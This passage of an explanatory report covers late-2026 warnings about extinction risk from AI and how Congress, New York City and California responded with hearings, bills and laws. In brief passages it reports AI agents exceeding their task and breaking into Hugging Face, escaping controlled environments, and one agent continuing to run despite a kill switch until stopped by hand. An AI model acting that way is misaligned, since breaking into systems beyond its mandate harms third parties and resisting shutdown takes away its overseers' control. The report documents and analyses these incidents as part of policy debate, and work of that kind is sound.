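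In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons are that AI systems have begun to help build their successors and that, over the summer, OpenAI's agents went beyond the task they had been given and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face was the victim, although The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* calls the incident a joint experiment and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* calls it a joint project.

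Amodei warns that within six to twelve months, more capable agents that misbehaved in this way could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast has a date and a size, so people will know by September 2027 whether this has happened. But he says only that it could happen, so a quiet year wouldn't prove him wrong. The break-in is solid evidence that AI agents can exceed their instructions and do real harm, but much weaker evidence that they would try to kill anyone.

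He also appeals to a duty to avoid both delay and haste. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he feels the harm of delay personally, and he calls building AI too fast "reckless". To respect both concerns, he proposes outside evaluators working inside each company, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with other governments. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but doesn't estimate how large the risk is now or how large it would be afterwards.

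That month's paper by 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, relies at least partly on trends. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that it cites tentative extrapolations suggesting that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. The paper is harder to dismiss as marketing than a chief executive's essay because some of its authors don't work for AI companies.

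Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that reactions to Amodei's essay ranged from calling it a marketing ploy to saying that pacing is nowhere near enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. A slowdown designed by the leading companies could easily protect their lead.

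One way to judge the offer is by what the company making it gives up. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI promised to match the commitment. Outsiders can check whether the evaluators arrive and what they are allowed to see. Neither commitment requires a company to train its next model more slowly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and so rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. A year earlier he had put the chance of things going really badly at 25 percent. The two positions are compatible if that number was his guess about how people would behave as well as about the technology. But in that case, his audience could learn very little from it about how much safer any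 particular decision would make them.

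## How legislators and governments have responded

Government officials have repeated warnings about existential risk from AI much more readily than estimates of its probability. Since 2023, a president of the European Commission, a British prime minister and several US senators have warned of human extinction or a loss of control over AI. The laws that followed deal with smaller disasters, such as an accident that kills more than 50 people, and most of the stronger proposals have failed or are waiting for a vote.

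### From Bletchley to Paris

In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen read the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel of experts on AI, like the one that advises governments on climate change. The statement called for making the risk a "global priority" but proposed no specific measures, so she could accept its warning and add her own proposal.

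In October 2023, shortly before hosting a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, British prime minister Rishi Sunak said in a speech that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely and extreme cases, but he gave no probability. He also said that people needn't lose sleep over this and that Britain wouldn't rush to regulate. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration includes no odds or deadline, and it mostly commits its signers to research and further meetings.

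Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings on AI. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recount in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the meetings led to a report about funding with little on guardrails, while bills on election deepfakes, high-risk systems and personal data all failed. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had urged him to hold public hearings, think the secrecy contributed to the bills' failure because neither the press nor the public learned why Congress needed to act. They may be right, but the very public warnings of 2026 haven't produced a federal law so far either.

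In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

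Officials in Washington and London dropped much of the safety language in early 2025. President Trump rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI oversight soon after returning to office, as WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* notes. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month. The US government had changed and both governments were more worried about falling behind, but no new evidence had shown that extinction was less likely.

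Vance later took the forecast in *AI 2027* seriously without accepting the demand to slow down. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it and was worried, but doubted that the United States could pause if China might not. Critics had feared that the story would have this effect on officials. But Vance already favored fast development before *AI 2027* came out, so the interview is weak evidence that the story changed his mind.

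### Coxon's post and Hubinger's number

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on September 8, 2026. He had worked there for only four months and gave up his equity by leaving, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). His post described what was at stake and gave a deadline. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the existential risk from AI at more than 10 percent within the next decade and said the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years".

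Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with earlier ones. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which complained that products had taken priority over safety, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on resigning from Anthropic in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, at least 16 times Leike's total. X counts a view whenever it shows someone a post, so these figures don't measure how many people read or believed the warning.

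### What members of Congress took up

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action that week. They seem to have rarely repeated Hubinger's 10 percent figure. They took the stakes and the urgency from the warning and added demands that many of them already had.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, invited colleagues to a private briefing and promised a bill to ban superintelligence. In August he had already asked AI companies to pause, so he didn't get the idea from Coxon. When he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill on September 23, Sanders asked whether people really want a machine that could act independently of human control, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). His argument depends on loss of control being possible, but it includes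 no threshold for how likely that must be. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who came closer to giving odds by calling an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI and the country's future. She demanded quick action but did not propose a policy. The House was in recess that week and had only four more working days before the November election.

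Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said on television, "This is scary stuff", and pointed to a bill he was discussing with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes the bill as aimed at nuclear and biological threats that AI makes possible. These dangers are smaller and more familiar than a machine that kills everyone, and people could cause them by misusing a system that works as intended. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts, and said it was clear that "we need to act now and not wait". The bill predated the alarm, however. The Indian Express reports that John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, had told Reuters in July that it would address "catastrophic risks".

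Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an AI agency like those that oversee nuclear energy and aviation. Those agencies apply numerical limits on risk. His proposal includes no such limits, which is understandable because nobody can yet calculate whether an AI system would meet them.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman about the break-in at Hugging Face. Because the break-in had already happened, they could ask for documents about it without taking a position on extinction.

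### Doubts about the warning

Legislators can support a new committee on AI without believing warnings of extreme danger. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually lose credibility. This lawmaker still supported a select committee on AI because it would spare their own staff the work of learning the subject.

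Others questioned Coxon's motives. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts about whether he had coordinated with nonprofits that give to liberal causes and warn that AI could destroy civilization. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said leaving was his own decision. Even if he had planned the post with a nonprofit, that wouldn't explain why Hubinger and other employees publicly agreed with him shortly before their company was due to sell shares.

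Optimists had a better argument, summarized by the Los Angeles Times, that past fears about nuclear power, overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug mostly came to nothing because people noticed the problems and fixed them. But Y2K supports acting on a warning as much as staying calm, since programmers spent years correcting old software because of the warnings. The optimists also expect that even a very strong AI would need people to build things for it, a point Richards and colleagues made in 2023.

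Trump said on September 10 that he wasn't concerned about extinction, but worried that the United States would end up in "a very bad position" if it didn't win the race for AI. He was warning about a different danger, losing to China, which is also urgent because China is catching up. He didn't dispute Hubinger's odds, but his position makes sense only if they are far too high or if slowing down wouldn't lower them. He doesn't reject every precaution, since he has also said that he favors kill switches, which let people shut down a dangerous system.

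Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the warnings as little more than fear of data centers and change, expressed in well-crafted tweets, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). He thought competition, cooperation among companies and open communication with the government could manage the risks. The Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time and had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, which gave Michael a reason to belittle the company's researchers. He may be right about why many people are afraid, but AI could be dangerous even if they fear it for bad reasons.

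Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22, speaking of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He also ordered the government to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its documents. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* infers that he didn't know the word has a specific meaning. If so, he and Sanders were partly talking about different things, since Sanders wants to ban machines that surpass people and Trump was promoting AI in general. Trump still opposes slowing AI down, whichever term is used.

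Later that month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with him under which internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord partly meets insiders' demand for outside scrutiny, but nobody can enforce it.

### How the Senate talks stalled

The Senate bill that Cruz and Klobuchar were discussing stalled less than three weeks after its introduction seemed imminent. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far it should go.

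By September 15, senators were considering a "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under it, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The next day, Everett and Gold judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the chance to act before the election was essentially gone. On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed to Everett and Gold that no committee would take up a bill before the election, and Cruz said he was frustrated (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

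The senators were divided over the demand. They already agreed that catastrophic risks deserved a law, and a higher or lower p(doom) would not have helped them decide which official should hold the power or how much a company should have to prove. Because time was limited, opponents could also easily stop the bill by prolonging the debate.

### New York asks for the odds

At a New York City Council hearing on October 5, Speaker Julie Menin asked AI companies how each would "quantify the risk" in the worst case, Dugan reported for The Wall Street Journal. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, replied that she didn't know. She added that it didn't matter whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable."

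This treats the stake as absolute, as one would expect from Philip Tetlock's work on taboo trade-offs. But a company that considers a 1 percent risk unacceptable and still plans to build more capable systems needs a further argument. It could claim that the risk is below 1 percent, that others would build the systems anyway, or that it will stop if it can't make them safe enough. Dwyer made none of these claims in the testimony that Dugan reports, and the first would have been hard to reconcile with not knowing what the risk was.

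Menin also asked about Altman's remark in Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. Dwyer answered that some risks are clearly unacceptable but that it is important for as many people as possible to benefit. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant lesser harms, but neither Altman nor Dwyer specified which harms are acceptable, which a regulator would need to know.

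Menin's question had the usual weakness of p(doom), because it didn't specify an event or a period. A company would find it harder to evade a question about how likely its next model is to cause more than 1,000 deaths within a year of release, how the company estimated that probability, and at what probability it would cancel the release.

Coxon, who also testified, thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, and said this could end in extinction. He didn't give a date this time. His forecast in September had included one, but no odds. His new odds were for losing control, so they can't be compared with Hubinger's 10 percent for extinction.

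The council was considering protection for whistleblowers and a city-run kill switch. The whistleblower proposal responds to a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer said she wasn't involved in that decision and that OpenAI has strong policies against retaliation. A city has no obvious way to shut down a model that runs in data centers in other states, so it is hard to see how the kill switch would work. Menin hopes New York's bills will become a template for national ones.

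### Why this warning spread

Coxon's argument was familiar, so something else has to explain the reaction. Comparing it with earlier warnings rules out some of the simpler explanations.

| Warning | Who gave it | Odds of extinction | AI agents had already broken out of tests | Most people opposed data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | A senior safety researcher leaving OpenAI | None | No | No |
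| Sharma, February 2026 | A safety researcher leaving Anthropic | None | No | Opinion was turning |
| Open letter, July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | None | Yes | Yes |
| Coxon, September 2026 | A researcher of four months' standing, backed by current staff | Above 10 percent, from Hubinger | Yes | Yes |

Hubinger's estimate alone can't explain Congress's reaction. Some of the best-known people in AI had already given similar or higher odds, as Axios points out, and Congress hadn't reacted this way. Hubinger's position at Anthropic may have mattered as much as his estimate.

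Seniority alone doesn't explain it either, since Geoffrey Hinton and Leike were far more prominent than Coxon. Unusually, people still employed at the company confirmed what Coxon said. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the Hindustan Times, called it the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. This is an exaggeration, because Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, though it may be true of members who don't sit on the relevant committees.

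ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills because agents had escaped from controlled environments that summer. The July letter also followed such an escape but drew much less attention. One likely reason is that the letter asked for tools to pace development and never mentioned extinction, while Coxon wrote that AI could kill us all. More incidents had also come to light by September.

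Lichtenberg emphasizes anger over data centers. Polls show that public opinion turned against the centers in February and March 2026, and in a later Reuters/Ipsos survey 77 percent worried about electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. People who already resent AI companies over their power bills may be quicker to believe that those companies are reckless. That would explain why the public was receptive, but not why the discussion turned to extinction rather than electricity.

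He also considers an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can start almost by accident, for instance when a few large accounts notice an early post. It can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so 100 million views are no evidence for or against what Coxon said. The idea is hard to test because it would fit almost any post that became famous.

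The explanations are most convincing in combination. The incidents and the data centers had created a receptive audience, which Leike had lacked. Coxon and his colleagues gave that audience a blunt claim from inside the industry, though which blunt claim it heard was probably a matter of luck. Members of Congress also faced an election in eight weeks, so silence was riskier for them than it had been for their predecessors in May 2023.

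### What the laws and bills measure

The main new laws were two California bills that Newsom signed around the day after Coxon's post, so legislators must have written and passed them earlier. One, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent organizations that check AI systems, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors. Sanders' bill and the other federal measures were still proposals in early December.

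These measures differ in what brings them into effect.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act, rules for the most capable general models | In force | Training that uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations |
| California's SB 53 | Law since 2025 | For its risk assessments, a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
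| Bill that Anthropic is lobbying for | Proposed | A risk of more than 50 people killed or injured, or $1 billion in damage |
| FRONTIER Act | In the House, under revision | For an emergency order, an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | For a shutdown order, certain catastrophic incidents that AI has caused |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity |

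The numerical triggers in these measures are counts of deaths, dollars or computing operations, not probabilities of extinction. The measures express likelihood only in words such as "foreseeable" and "imminent". Public arguments about p(doom) instead give an exact percentage for an event that hardly anyone defines. The legislators' approach is easier to apply because a court can establish whether an accident killed 51 people, and companies and skeptics can accept the rule without agreeing about extinction. Even the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, who doubt that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, think a serious AI accident is likely by 2050.

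But some of these triggers may come too late for the danger Coxon described. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Hubinger's estimate wouldn't meet that standard, because he thinks the risk from present models is low and expects the danger within a decade. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow a shutdown order after a system had caused a catastrophic incident. That helps if AI fails in small ways before large ones, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that it will.

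The bill Anthropic supports has a similar limit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, an outside evaluator who found that such a danger was imminent would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to convince a federal judge to block the model, and no other agency could stop a release. Requiring evidence and a judge protects companies from an arbitrary ban, but a judge could demand proof that nobody can supply before a disaster. The judge would also have to decide how likely the harm must be, since the reported threshold specifies only its size.

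The duty of care that senators discussed in September would have come closest to using probability estimates. In ordinary negligence cases, American courts sometimes call a precaution reasonable if it costs less than the harm it prevents, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a precaution would remove a thousandth of the risk that AI kills everyone, and a court values each of 335 million American lives at $10 million. At a 10 percent risk, the developer should be willing to spend up to $335 billion on the precaution. At 0.01 percent, the upper limit of Yann LeCun's estimate, the figure is $335 million. A court that took this approach would have to choose between estimates like Hinton's and LeCun's, with no better way of choosing than anyone else has.

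Sanders and Casar propose banning a kind of system, which avoids the need to estimate the odds of catastrophe. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion is close to what most people call AGI, so the ban would apply well before machines greatly surpass humans. Someone who thinks AGI would be safe and only superintelligence dangerous could therefore oppose the bill despite agreeing with its title.

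Crowell & Moring lists other criteria in the bill's definition, including a system's ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Agents have already broken into another company's systems, and one OpenAI agent reportedly kept going despite a kill switch until people stopped it by hand. The bill would ban some existing systems if meeting any one of these criteria were enough, but it would ban far fewer systems if they had to meet all of them.

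The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has rules in place. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Union uses the same threshold, but requires developers to assess and reduce risks rather than stop. Violators of the bill could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. In making that comparison, they treat the danger as literal, as the Center for AI Safety did in its 2023 headline.

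### After the midterm elections

On November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. The share was 65 percent among Democrats and 39 percent among Republicans, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

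The poll asked about AI and data centers together, so it can't show how many voters were thinking of extinction. Voters passed about 33 local ballot measures restricting data centers, mostly because of utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, which suggests that many had more ordinary worries. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks few people voted based on AI outside some local races, even though the election result could decide what happens to AI.

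He expects Congress to pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Political groups funded by the AI industry did badly in the election, so members of Congress may fear them less. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house. If everyone voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

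Hashim thinks Trump might sign such a law because he hates losing and may blame his advisers for the defeat. This is a guess about Trump's mood, and the evidence since then points the other way. After the election he was still writing that he was "100% in favor" of superintelligence, by which he means AI. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is more cautious and warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election. It expects hearings and demands for documents first, since the majority can order those without the president. House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

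Some Democrats want to go much further. The day after the midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, one user replied that he had terminal lung cancer and asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life. Economic models like Bostrom's are meant to quantify the harm of such a delay. A legislator who supports a pause has to be able to explain it to him, and an estimate of how much the pause would lower the risk from AI would help.

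Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. She also wants audits when AI systems help build their successors, the development the July letter warned about. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill, hasn't agreed to her changes, and she may go ahead without him. Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January lapse, so Sanders and Casar will also have to reintroduce theirs.

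Democrats also disagree about who should handle the subject. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee, but some incoming committee leaders in the House are lobbying against a similar panel there because it would take work away from their committees. In the Senate, Schumer, who won another term as Democratic leader on December 1, hasn't said where he stands.

The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on December 4 about which ideas could make it into a final law. Sanders had just called AI development a national emergency and said it was "insane" to keep building something that many experts say people can't control. A limit on selling advanced chips to China seemed closest to passing, and leaders of both parties in the House wanted to add it to the annual defense bill. The proposal had gained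 momentum from a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese agent, and had little to do with the risk of extinction.
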